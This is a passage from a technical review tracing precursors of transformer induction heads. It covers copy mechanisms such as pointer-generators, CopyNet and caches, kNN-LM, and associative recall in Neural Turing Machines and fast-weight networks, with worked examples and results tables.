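If we split CopyNet's normaliser Z into a generating part Z_g and a copying part Z_c, its formula has the same form as this one, with Z_g/Z in place of p_gen. In CopyNet, however, this fraction is determined by the individual scores. See and colleagues preferred a separate gate because it can raise or lower the probabilities of all copied words at once. The gate adds only 1,153 parameters to a network of 21.5 million.

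The training signal is again the ordinary loss. The results on the CNN/Daily Mail news dataset were:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

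The pointer alone added about five points of ROUGE-1. It also fixed conspicuous errors. In a story about Muhammadu Buhari's election in Nigeria, the model without a pointer wrote UNK for the new president's name and turned his promise to "thwart criminals" into one to "destabilize nigeria's economy", while the pointer-generator got both right. Still, using an article's first three sentences as the summary beat every version of the model.

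The pointer-generator still repeated itself a lot, so See and colleagues added a coverage mechanism. They kept a running sum of past attention, fed it into the attention computation and penalised the model for attending again to places it had already covered. This nearly eliminated the repetition. An induction head has the opposite effect, because it makes a sequence more likely to recur once it has started to.

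### How much the summariser copied

Early in training p_gen was about 0.30, and it rose to about 0.53 by the end. At test time it averaged 0.17, so copying received an average weight of 83%. Whole sentences from the article made up 35% of the model's summary sentences, compared with 1.3% in the human-written references. See and colleagues think p_gen is higher in training because the model is given the correct previous word at each step, whereas at test time it has to continue from its own output.

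Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, found a similar mean p_gen of 0.204 in the released model. Much of what the model did generate was punctuation. Of the tokens for which p_gen exceeded 0.95, 92.1% ended a sentence. The model often shortened a sentence by copying its start and then generating a full stop.

How much the model copies depends heavily on the data. Wilber and colleagues also trained it on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries that borrow less of the article's wording. It rarely copied on that dataset, and when it did, it mostly copied names and quotations.

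To copy a whole sentence, the model has to move its attention forward one word at a time, but no part of the formula makes it do so. It might track position, as in Durrett's account, or learn a form of prefix matching. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the article in both directions, so its state at "Blick" can contain information about the "Zor" before it, and the decoder receives the word it has just written as input. That is enough information to attend to "Blick" because "Zor" came before it, at least if "Zor" has its own vector rather than one shared with all other unknown words.

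Neither See and colleagues nor Wilber and colleagues tested which of these the attention had learned. But in a sample summary, Wilber and colleagues noticed that the copying distribution was uncertain and p_gen high at words such as "has" and "managed", which occurred several times in the article. They suggest that generation may break ties when there are several possible continuations to copy. The idealised induction rule also splits its attention in this situation.

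### Selective read: finding the last word in the source

CopyNet has a component that helps it get from one copied word to the next. In an ordinary decoder, the only direct input from the last output word is its embedding. CopyNet adds a second vector, the selective read, built from the encoder states at the positions where that same word occurs in the source. For the last output word y_(t−1), it is

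$$\zeta(y_{t-1})=\sum_{\tau}\rho_\tau h_\tau,\qquad \rho_\tau=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{K}\,p(x_\tau,\text{copy}\mid s_{t-1}) & \text{if } x_\tau=y_{t-1}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant K makes the weights sum to one. If the word does not occur in the source, the selective read is a vector of zeros.

Take "Zor Blick met Ann." as the source, and suppose the decoder has just written "Zor":

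1. CopyNet compares "Zor" with every source word and finds it at position 1, which gets all the weight.
2. The selective read is therefore h₁, the encoder state at that position. It goes into the decoder's next state.
3. The new decoder state scores every source position for copying. In a well-trained network position 2 scores highest, and the decoder writes "Blick".
4. The next selective read returns h₂, from which the decoder can go on to "met" or leave the copied passage.

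Gu and colleagues describe the second and third steps as setting the location to "location+1". The behaviour is [A][B] … [A] → [B], the same as an induction head's, except that [A][B] is in the source and the second [A] is in the output. The selective read finds "Zor" in the source whether the decoder copied the word or generated it from its vocabulary. It also works for unknown words, because it compares the words themselves and not their embeddings.

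CopyNet's selective read goes to "Zor", and only the copying step that follows reaches "Blick". Prefix matching means attending to "Blick" because "Zor" precedes it, so the selective read on its own is not prefix matching. CopyNet is therefore a poor match for the standard induction circuit, where a previous-token head has already put the identity of "Zor" into the key at "Blick".

CopyNet is a much better match for the second algorithm, the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of in GPT-2. Its selective read finds the previous "Zor", as the earlier head does. The decoder state serves as the query that moves one position forward, and the copying scores correspond to the induction head's attention.

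The step forward is the least certain part of the comparison. Gu and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and say that the exact addressing strategy is hard to verify directly. Their main evidence is that CopyNet can copy fairly long runs of unknown words. These words carry almost no meaning for the network, so it presumably relies on their location. With familiar words, the decoder could instead search for a trace of the upcoming "Blick", which h₁ may contain because the encoder also reads the source backwards.

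The selective read also handles repeated words differently from the idealised induction rule. Suppose the source continues "Zor Quill left." and the decoder has just written "Zor". If the previous step gave the first "Zor" a copying probability of 0.6 and the second 0.2, their weights in the selective read are 0.75 and 0.25. These weights partly reflect which "Zor" CopyNet was copying, and Gu and colleagues found that the weight was often concentrated on a single position. The idealised induction rule would split its attention evenly between "Blick" and "Quill", though trained induction heads can resolve some of these cases by matching on more than one token.

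CopyNet is a very close precedent for the behaviour of induction heads, five years before the first Anthropic paper on them. It looks up the last word it produced in the input and favours the word that followed it there. But its designers built the test for equality into the network rather than leaving the network to learn it.

### CopyNext: an explicit step to the next token

*CopyNext* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2020) made moving forward to the next input token a separate operation. The task was nested named entity recognition, which means marking and labelling names and similar expressions in a sentence, including those inside longer ones. In "last year", for instance, "last" can also be an entity.

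Their decoder writes a sequence of three kinds of symbols: a position where an expression starts, a CopyNext symbol (CN) that extends the expression by one token, and a label that ends it. For "Zor Blick met Ann." the correct output might be 1, CN, PERSON, 4, PERSON. At each step one softmax covers all the options:

$$y_t=\mathrm{softmax}\left([\,s_t;\,l_t;\,c_t\,]\right),\qquad s_t^i=e_i\cdot d_t$$

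Here s_t holds a score for each source position, l_t a score for each label, and c_t the score for CN. As before, e_i is an encoder state and d_t the decoder state. If the decoder outputs CN after position i, its next input is the encoder state e_(i+1). The model is trained with cross-entropy loss against the correct sequence of symbols, which includes every CN in its place.

CopyNext scored 86.7 on F1, which combines the share of predicted entities that are correct with the share of real ones found. An otherwise similar model without the CN symbol, which had to point to every token separately, scored 83.5. A slower system that searches exhaustively over possible entities scored 91.4. Both CopyNext and the model without the CN symbol were 16.7 times as fast as that system, so the symbol improved accuracy but not speed.

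Despite its name, CopyNext is further from prefix matching than CopyNet is. It gets from "Zor" to "Blick" by adding one to the position it already holds, position 1, without searching for "Zor". To return to "Zor" later, the decoder would have to point there again using its learned scores. CopyNext hard-codes the shift to the next position, which CopyNet has to learn, but it lacks CopyNet's hard-coded lookup. An induction head has to learn both the lookup and the shift.

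Other designs copy whole passages instead of stepping through the source token by token. *Sequential Copying Networks* (2018) predicts where a passage starts and ends, and copies everything in between. The decoder in *Copy that! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans* (2020) can copy a long passage in a single step. Its training has to account for the many ways to produce the same output, for example word by word or in pairs, and favours the longest possible passages.

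### Built-in copying and learned copying

All of these models can reproduce a word regardless of its meaning, as the OV circuit of an induction head also does. A pointer always reproduces the word exactly, because the program outputs whatever is at the chosen position. An induction head copies only if training produces weights that raise the logit of whichever token it attends to, so researchers need tests such as the eigenvalue measure to find out how well it copies.

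Pointer-generators and induction heads also differ in how copying changes the prediction. A pointer-generator adds probabilities. If p_gen is 0.2 and "Blick" receives 0.9 of the attention, the name gets a probability of at least 0.72, however unlikely it is under the vocabulary distribution. An induction head adds to the name's logit, which multiplies its odds, so a name that starts out very unlikely can stay unlikely. Later layers can also use or counteract what the head has written, while a pointer-generator mixes in its copying distribution after the rest of the computation for that word is complete. CopyNet falls between the two because its copying and generation scores compete in a shared softmax, but a word that can be both copied and generated gets the sum of its two probabilities.

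CopyNet and the pointer-generator copy only from a separate source text. An induction head could copy a phrase like "Zor Blick" from earlier in the summary, but these two models could not if the phrase was missing from the article. This difference is not fundamental, and the pointer sentinel mixture model had already removed it in 2016 by pointing to recent words in a language model's own context.

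A more important difference is how much of the mechanism was designed and how much was learned. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that induction heads are regular attention heads that learn the mechanism in standard training, not a modified type. The designers of pointer models built in a way for a source word to reach the output, but they differed in how much else they supplied. Gulcehre and colleagues trained their model with labels for when and where to copy, whereas CopyNet and the pointer-generator learned both from the ordinary loss. Those two models may well have learned more of the induction rule than their designers built in, but the studies of them didn't examine how the trained attention worked.

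The original reason for pointers also became weaker. Gulcehre and colleagues had already mentioned using units smaller than words, such as characters, and a model using word pieces can assemble "Blick" without a separate copying mechanism. According to Durrett's slides, copying typically helps a bit and attention captures most of the benefit, but expanding the vocabulary is critical for some tasks. Explicit copying and induction heads seem partly interchangeable, since transformers developed fewer induction heads when Godey and Artzi gave them a copying module.

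## Predicting the word that followed last time: cache language models and pointer mixtures

The kind of copying an induction head does, within a single text, goes back to language models for speech recognition around 1990. These models relied on the fact that a word is much more likely than usual to appear in a document where it has already appeared. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) gives the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers but only 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole.

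### Caches of recent words

A cache language model keeps a list of recent words and raises their probability. In *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*, Kuhn and de Mori (1990) compared the list to a computer's cache memory. A first version of the model, in Kuhn's *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* (1988), gave each part of speech its own cache of up to 200 words. It predicted the next word's part of speech from those of the two words before it. Within each part of speech, it mixed a word's long-run frequency with its share of the cache.

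In preliminary tests, giving the cache a weight of 0.2 made the correct singular noun 2.3 times as probable on average. For prepositions, a weight of 0.5 made the correct word 7.5 times as probable. Kuhn had expected the cache to help mainly with content words such as nouns, which come in bursts. He suggested that it helped more with prepositions because there are few different ones, so their frequencies in the cache are more reliable.

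In this model, the preceding words affect only the predicted part of speech. The model then raises the probability of every recent noun according to how often it has occurred, regardless of which words came before it. A simpler cache, with one list for all words, shows the limitation. After "Zor Blick met Ann. Zor", it gives "Zor" a probability of 2/6 and every other token 1/6, so it favours repeating "Zor" over continuing with "Blick".

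Three years later, *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*, by Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues at IBM, added the missing condition by counting single words, pairs and triples in a window of recent text. The pair counts give the share of times each word followed the current one. "Zor" has occurred once before, followed by "Blick", so the pair counts give "Blick" a probability of 1. The triple counts add nothing because they have no match. If single words, pairs and triples have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the cache gives "Blick" a probability of 0.25 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.54. With a weight of 0.2 for the cache, the final probability is at least 0.108.

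The pair count is the idealised induction rule with exact matching. If "Zor" had two different continuations, the pair count would split the probability between them, as the rule does. The triple count corresponds to matching on two tokens. Redwood Research found that trained induction heads partly do this. The rule was therefore published as a way of predicting text thirty years before the first Anthropic paper.

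The IBM group measured the benefit in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in nats. Its ordinary trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, had a perplexity of 262 on about 4,000 words of dictated insurance documents. This is the perplexity of choosing evenly among 262 words. A cache of single words lowered the perplexity to 230, and the full cache lowered it to 202. Each step reduced the loss by 0.13 nats, so counting which words had followed which helped as much as counting the words themselves. Moving some of the weight from triples to pairs lowered the perplexity to 190.

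In actual speech recognition, the full cache reduced errors by 10% on average, and the reduction grew from about 6% in the first 100 words of a document to 24% after the first 500. But a cache of single words did almost as well. The test covered only 14 documents, averaging about 360 words each, so there were probably few repeated word pairs for the full cache to use.

### The continuous cache

Exact counts treat two contexts as either the same or different. Grave, Joulin and Usunier replaced them with the hidden states of a recurrent network. At each position i, their cache stores the state h_i together with the word that came next, x_(i+1). To predict the word after position t, it compares the current state h_t with every stored state and adds up the matches for each word:

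$$p_{\text{cache}}(w)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\mathbf{1}[x_{i+1}=w]\,\exp(\theta\,h_t^{\top}h_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\exp(\theta\,h_t^{\top}h_i)}$$

The bracket is 1 if w is the stored word and 0 otherwise, and θ controls how strongly the cache favours close matches. The final prediction mixes this distribution with the network's own, using a fixed weight λ for the cache:

$$p(w)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(w)+\lambda\,p_{\text{cache}}(w)$$

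Writing j for i + 1 makes the comparison with the induction head direct. Up to normalisation, the weight of the word at position j is

$$\underbrace{\exp\left(x_t^{\top}W\,x_{j-1}\right)}_{\text{idealised induction rule}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\exp\left(\theta\,h_t^{\top}h_{j-1}\right)}_{\text{continuous cache}}$$

Both formulas match the current position against position j − 1 and raise the score of the word at position j. If every hidden state contained only its current word, as a vector with a single 1, the two scores would be identical except that one uses θ and the other β. The sums differ slightly because the cache also includes j = t, which lets it copy the current word as the word that followed the previous one.

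For the running example, suppose the state at the final "Zor" has a dot product of 0.8 with the state at the first "Zor" and 0.2 with each of the others:

| Stored word | State stored with it | Dot product | θ = 0 | θ = 5 | θ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blick | at the first "Zor" | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| met | at "Blick" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Ann | at "met" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
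| . | at "Ann" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Zor | at the full stop | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

At θ = 0 the matches don't matter, and the result is the old cache of single words. At θ = 5 the cache strongly favours "Blick". With λ = 0.2, the final probability of "Blick" is about 0.17, even if the network alone gives it almost no probability.

### Matching whole states from outside the network

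The dot products in the example are assumed, and a real network might not produce them. The network uses its hidden state to predict the next word, so two states are similar when they lead to similar predictions, even if the current words differ. The cache can therefore find a useful match after a different word, such as "Dr" instead of "Mr", but it can also miss a repeated word in an unfamiliar context. If the network treats "Zor" and "Ann" alike, as two names, the cache will raise the probability of both "Blick" and the full stop that followed "Ann". An induction head instead compares individual tokens.

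Grave and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM, then added the cache at test time and chose θ and λ on held-out text. The network never learned to store or look up anything, and the designers built in the one-step shift by pairing each state with the next word. A transformer has to learn both the shift and the comparison during training. The cache changes only the final probabilities, as copying does in a pointer-generator.

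Because the cache needs no training, running it over thousands of words takes little computation. Its drawback is that λ stays the same whether or not the next word is in the cache. The effect of this is visible on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. In the main set, where the missing word appears earlier in more than 83% of the passages, the cache lowered perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In a control set, where the word appears earlier in only 14%, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129.

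### The pointer sentinel mixture

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), published three months earlier, described a language model that learns when to copy. They were concerned with names. If a text mentions a person again two paragraphs after introducing them, an LSTM has to carry the name in its hidden state the whole way. Ordinary attention can retrieve the name, but it averages the vectors of the words it attends to. If "January" and "March" get equal attention, the average may be closest to "February". A pointer avoids this because it adds up probabilities for actual words instead of averaging their vectors.

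The model turns its current state into a query q with a learned matrix and bias, and takes the dot product of q with each state in a window of the last 100 words. It also takes the dot product with a learned vector s, the sentinel, and puts all the scores through one softmax. The sentinel's share, g, is the copy gate. It goes to the vocabulary, and the rest goes to the words in the window:

$$p(w)=g\,p_{\text{vocab}}(w)+\sum_{i:\,x_i=w}a_i$$

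where a_i is the softmax weight of position i. In the running example, suppose the state at "Blick" has a score of 3, the other five positions have scores of 0 and the sentinel has a score of 2. The exponentials are 20.1, five times 1, and 7.4, which sum to 32.5. "Blick" gets 0.62 and the vocabulary gets 0.23. If the score for "Blick" falls to 0, the vocabulary's share rises to 0.55, although the sentinel's own score hasn't changed. The gate depends on whether the window contains a good match, which a fixed λ cannot do. Induction heads have something similar in the first token of the text, where they put their attention when they find no match.

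The pointer selects the word at the position it matches, not the word after it. To predict "Blick", the query formed at the final "Zor" has to match the state at "Blick". It can do so because of recurrence. Each state h_i is computed from the word x_i and the previous state h_(i−1), so the state at "Blick" can still contain information about "Zor". In this model, recurrence can do the job that a previous-token head does in a transformer:

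| Mechanism | Position that the match selects | How "Zor" becomes linked to "Blick" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous cache | the first "Zor" | The program stores each state with the next word |
| Pointer sentinel mixture | "Blick" | The recurrent network carries "Zor" into the next state |
| Induction head | "Blick" | A previous-token head copies "Zor" into Blick's vector |

Of the two 2016 models, the pointer sentinel mixture is therefore closer to the standard induction circuit. Grave and colleagues drew nearly the same distinction, noting that Merity's group used a hidden state to represent the current input, while their own model used it to represent the output. They also noted that only the pointer needs a learned transformation between present and past states.

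It is less clear whether the trained pointer followed the induction rule. Merity and colleagues published several examples in which the pointer dominated the prediction. In one, after "dressed like gen.", the pointer chose "douglas" from "gen. douglas", 97 words earlier. The correct word was "noriega", but the choice fits the [A][B] … [A] → [B] pattern over almost the full window. In another, after "mr.", it chose "rosenthal" from "bruce rosenthal", 65 words earlier. Exact prefix matching cannot explain this choice, because the preceding word there is "bruce". The researchers described the pointer as having learned to find the last name of a recently mentioned person, which would explain both cases. They did not test the two explanations by changing the preceding word.

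### How much copying lowered the loss

Both mechanisms lowered perplexity considerably on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that Merity's group built for the purpose. WikiText-2 has 2 million words of training text and WikiText-103 has 103 million, but they share the same test articles. All the models in the table are LSTMs:

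| Test | Mechanism added | Perplexity without | Perplexity with | Drop in loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penn Treebank | Pointer sentinel | 80.6 | 70.9 | 0.13 |
| Penn Treebank | Continuous cache | 82.3 | 72.1 | 0.13 |
| WikiText-2 | Pointer sentinel, 100 words | 100.9 | 80.8 | 0.22 |
| WikiText-2 | Continuous cache, 100 words | 99.3 | 81.6 | 0.20 |
| WikiText-2 | Continuous cache, 2,000 words | 99.3 | 68.9 | 0.37 |
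| WikiText-103 | Continuous cache, 100 words | 48.7 | 44.8 | 0.08 |
| WikiText-103 | Continuous cache, 2,000 words | 48.7 | 40.8 | 0.18 |

With a window of 100 words, the learned pointer and the untrained cache did about equally well. Most of the cache's advantage came from its larger size. The cache's gain shrank by about half when the LSTM was trained on fifty times as much text, and that LSTM did better without a cache than the other did with one. The pointer helped most with rare words, as its designers had hoped, but the model also relied on it for common ones such as "billion" and "said".

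### kNN-LM: a cache of the whole training corpus

A cache can also include text from before the current document. In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) used approximate nearest-neighbour search to extend the cache to millions of stored states. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) then applied the idea to a transformer and its entire training corpus. They called their model kNN-LM, after the *k* nearest neighbours it retrieves.

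They ran a trained transformer over all 103 million words of WikiText-103. For each word, they stored a vector representing the text before it (the key) and the word itself (the value). At test time, the model finds the 1,024 stored keys closest to the current vector f and computes

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(w)\propto\sum_{i:\,v_i=w}\exp\left(-d(k_i,f)\right)$$

where k_i and v_i are the retrieved keys and values and d is the squared distance. It then mixes the result with the transformer's own prediction, as the continuous cache does, with a weight of 0.25 for the retrieved words. This lowered the perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, or by 0.15 nats, without further training.

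The one-step shift is the same as before, but the match can depend on much more than the last word. In one example, the current text ended in "a significant impact on the". Many training passages contain "impact on the", followed by "district", "game" and other words. The model put nearly all the weight on a passage about the same New Zealand rugby team, where the next word was "development", the correct prediction. Mixing in an ordinary n-gram model, which matches only exact words, improved perplexity by just 0.2 points.

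Searching a larger corpus could replace some training. A transformer trained on 100 million words had a perplexity of 19.59 on a separate Wikipedia test. Letting it search 3 billion words lowered this to 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a transformer trained on all 3 billion. But kNN-LM finds what followed a similar context in other texts, while an induction head uses only the model's current text, so it can pick up a pairing like "Zor Blick" that no other text contains.

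Khandelwal and colleagues also added a continuous cache to the same transformer, but perplexity fell only from 18.65 to 18.27. That is a drop of 0.02 nats, compared with 0.18 for the LSTM on the same test set. They suggested that transformers can perhaps learn such lookups with their own attention, which is close to predicting induction heads two years in advance. kNN-LM did improve the transformer, so some kinds of retrieval could still help it. The cache's small gain is consistent with the transformer already copying from earlier in the document, though the researchers didn't look for attention heads that do this. Godey and Artzi later got no gain from a cache.

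### What LSTMs copied without a cache

The much larger gain for LSTMs raises the question of how well they could copy on their own. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) investigated this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* by altering the preceding text at test time and measuring how much worse a trained LSTM's predictions became. They found that the LSTM used about 200 tokens of context on average.

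To study copying, they looked at words that had already appeared in the previous 300 tokens. They either deleted all earlier occurrences of the word to be predicted, or deleted everything more than 50 tokens back. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity increased as follows:

| Where the next word had appeared before | After deleting only that word | After deleting all text beyond 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
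| Within the last 50 tokens | almost 9% | about 3.5% |
| Only further back | 2% | 12% |

For nearby words, the exact word mattered most, so the LSTM seems to have copied it. For more distant words, the general subject of the text mattered and the individual word hardly did. Replacing a nearby word raised perplexity by up to 14%, more than deleting it did.

The deletion test does not distinguish the induction rule from a simple preference for recent words, because removing "Blick" from the context would hurt predictions under either. A direct test would leave "Blick" in place and change the "Zor" before it. Another of the group's experiments comes closer to this. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on the loss, although replacing them with unrelated text did. Shuffling breaks up pairs like "Zor Blick" without removing the words, so the LSTM can't have relied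 much on which word had followed which at that distance. An induction head can use that information because attention reaches distant positions as directly as near ones.

The same paper shows where the continuous cache made up for this weakness. On WikiText-2, removing the cache raised perplexity by 53% for words that had appeared only in the distant text, compared with 32% for words from the last 50 tokens. The cache made predictions worse for words that had not appeared at all, which were 20% of the words in WikiText-2 and 36% in the Penn Treebank.

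### Repetition loops in GPT-2

Transformers showed a much stronger tendency to continue repeated text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. When the model always chose the most probable next token, 73.66% of its texts ended in a loop (a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times), compared with 0.28% of human texts.

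The researchers also found that the vast majority of phrases, regardless of length, became more probable with each repetition. This held even for phrases sampled at random instead of taken from human writing, so familiarity with the phrase can't explain the effect. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues used similar input when they tested attention heads on repeated random tokens.

A preference for recent words could partly explain these loops, but it would raise the probability of all the words in the phrase at once, and a loop requires the right word at each step. An induction head provides that word. The idealised rule does not explain why the word's probability keeps rising, because each repetition adds irrelevant positions as well as matches. The probability would keep rising if some attention went by default to a fixed position, such as the first token of the text. Suppose each match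 has an attention score of 5, the first token has a score of 7 and the other positions are negligible. The share of attention on the correct continuation is then 0.12 with one match, 0.21 with two and 0.40 with five. Heads that match on more than one token would have a similar effect, since longer matches become available after the first repetition.

Holtzman and colleagues attributed the problem to the way programs choose tokens and to people's tendency to avoid stating the obvious, which means they rarely write the most probable text. They did not look for a mechanism inside GPT-2. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.95, loops fell to 0.36%.

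Later work attributed more of the repetition to training. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that repetition in the training data correlates strongly with repetition in the output, and that blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training makes the output much less repetitive. This fits the view that models learn to copy because copying helps them predict their training text. Models newer than GPT-2 still repeat themselves. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on small language models that transcribe documents, describes loops in which each repetition makes the next more likely.

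### Loss by position

The last piece of earlier evidence is that loss falls along the text. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that this fall follows a power law either because of correlations in language or because of a general feature of the architecture and its training. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) supports the first explanation. Video models showed the same kind of curve from frame to frame, but image models did not, and their loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* likewise starts from the hypothesis that the entropy of the next token falls as a power law with the length of the context. Because the curve depends so much on the data, it reveals little about how a model uses its context, and copying is only one possible way.

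Two findings by Kaplan and colleagues look more suggestive in hindsight. Their models learned to use short-range information before longer-range information during training. They also left one-layer models out of their fit of loss against computing power, because the step from one layer to two caused a noticeable lump in the data, which they did not explain. Induction heads may have contributed to the lump, since they need two layers, but a second layer also adds other abilities.

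## Finding an item and returning the next one: associative recall in memory networks

Caches and pointers help with ordinary text, where a model can often predict the right word in several ways. Other researchers trained networks on random sequences in which the network must find an earlier item and return the one that came after it. This task, associative recall, started as a demonstration for networks with an external memory. Since 2022 it has been a standard test of whether a new architecture can do without attention.

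### Neural Turing Machines: look up, then shift by one

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a neural network, called the controller, to a table of numbered memory locations that each hold a vector. The controller can write to and erase from the table. It reads by giving each location a weight and taking the weighted sum of the vectors, as an attention head does with values.

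To choose the weights, the controller first outputs a vector k and compares it with the content of every location. (Graves and colleagues call k a key, although it plays the role of a transformer's query.) It can then shift the resulting weights along the table and sharpen them:

$$w^c(i)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta K[k,M(i)]\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta K[k,M(j)]\right)},\qquad \tilde w(i)=\sum_j w^c(j)\,s(i-j),\qquad w(i)=\frac{\tilde w(i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_j \tilde w(j)^{\gamma}}$$

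M(i) is the vector at location i, and K is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. The controller also outputs the distribution s over possible shifts, the sharpening exponent γ, and β, which sets how selective the lookup is. The formulas leave out a gate that can replace the lookup with the previous step's weights, so that the controller can move through the table without searching again.

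Suppose four locations hold "Zor", "Blick", "met" and "Ann", and k has a similarity of 1 to "Zor" and 0.2 to each of the others. With β = 5, the lookup puts 0.95 of the weight on "Zor". If s gives 0.9 to a shift of one and 0.1 to no shift, "Blick" then has a weight of 0.85 and "Zor" has 0.11. Sharpening with γ = 2 raises the weight on "Blick" to 0.98.

In the recall task, each item was three random six-bit vectors, with a delimiter between items. After two to six items, the network received one of them again and had to output the item that had followed it. The Neural Turing Machine got close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while an LSTM still made errors after a million. The version whose controller had no memory of its own was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice as long as the longest lists in training. At 15 items, its average loss was still below 1 bit per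 sequence on an 18-bit answer.

Graves and colleagues inspected the memory during a test sequence and worked out what the network had learned to do:

1. At the delimiter after each item, the controller writes a compressed version of the whole item into one location. The vectors of the next item go into the locations that follow.
2. When the query arrives, the controller computes the same compressed version of it and uses this to look up the location from step 1.
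3. It shifts the weights by one, which takes it to the start of the next item, and reads on from there.

Their evidence is that the pattern of reads and writes closely fits this account. They didn't alter the memory to see whether the answer changed.

### Comparison with the induction circuit

| | Neural Turing Machine | Standard induction circuit | Pointer arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Writes a summary of "Zor" just before "Blick" | Previous-token head copies "Zor" into Blick's vector | Each vector already contains its position |
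| What the match finds | The summary of "Zor" | "Blick" | The first "Zor" |
| Step from "Zor" to "Blick" | After the match, by shifting the weights | Before the match | After the match, by adding one to the position |
| Output | Reads the stored vectors | Raises the logit of "Blick" | Raises the logit of "Blick" |

The standard circuit shifts in advance, so a single match leads directly to the answer. The Neural Turing Machine matches first and then shifts, as in pointer arithmetic. It would have been closer to the standard circuit if it had stored the summary of "Zor" in the same location as "Blick", because it would not have needed to shift.

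A trained network was therefore following this version of the algorithm seven years before the first Anthropic paper. Its designers had built in both the lookup and the shift, and had pointed out that combining them lets the network jump to a location next to the one it finds. The network had to learn when to combine them and what to write as an address.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to language modelling. Each sequence had 200 bits, drawn from a random table that gave the probability of a 1 after each of the 32 possible runs of five bits. Every sequence had a new table, so the network had to learn it from the sequence itself. If a run has been followed by N₀ zeros and N₁ ones so far, the best estimate of the probability that a 1 comes next is (N₁ + ½)/(N₀ + N₁ + 1). When a run recurred, the network read from the same memory location as before and then wrote to it. Graves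 and colleagues took this to mean that it was counting the zeros and ones that followed each run. The network predicted slightly better than an LSTM but never reached the optimum. If they are right about the counting, the network had learned to do roughly what programmers had specified for word pairs and triples in IBM's cache.

### Key-value pairs and fast weights

In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) used a simpler task. The network reads a string such as "c9k8j3f1??c" and has to answer "9", the digit that came after "c". Each pair is a letter key followed by a digit value, and no letter appears in two pairs.

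In Graves and colleagues' task, every item except the first and last is both an answer and a possible query, so the network has to store the order of the whole list. In a key-value task, only the pairing matters. The network doesn't have to store the fact that "k" came after "9", because reordering the pairs wouldn't change the answer. The induction rule solves both tasks when keys and values are single adjacent tokens, but a network that solves the key-value task may have learned a narrower rule, such as binding each digit to the letter before it.

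Ba and colleagues gave a recurrent network a second weight matrix, A, that changes with every character. The fast weights in this matrix fade by a factor λ at each step and take in the current hidden state h(t):

$$A(t)=\lambda A(t-1)+\eta\,h(t)h(t)^{\top},\qquad A(t)\,h=\eta\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-\tau}\left[h(\tau)^{\top}h\right]h(\tau)$$

The second formula applies A to a state h. This is attention over all past hidden states, without the softmax and with less weight on older ones. With the paper's λ of 0.95, a state from 20 steps back has about 36% of its original weight.

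The dot products between hidden states resemble those in the continuous cache, which Grave and colleagues published two months later. But fast weights return the matching state itself instead of the next word, so recurrence has to carry "c" into the state at "9", as in the pointer sentinel mixture. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for networks with different numbers of recurrent units:

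| Network | 20 units | 50 units | 100 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple recurrent network | 62.11 | 60.23 | 0.34 |
| LSTM | 60.81 | 1.85 | 0 |
| LSTM with an associative memory | 60.13 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Fast weights | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |

Fast weights made a small network much better at this task. But an ordinary LSTM with 100 units made no errors, so a perfect score is not evidence that a network has a mechanism like attention.

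Later researchers treated the two tasks as one. *Rotational Unit of Memory* (2017) used strings like those of Ba and colleagues, called the task associative recall, and described it as finding the key and retrieving the next character. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) credits Ba and colleagues with introducing the task, although Graves and colleagues had used the name two years before Ba and colleagues' work.

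### An "induction head" test for state-space models

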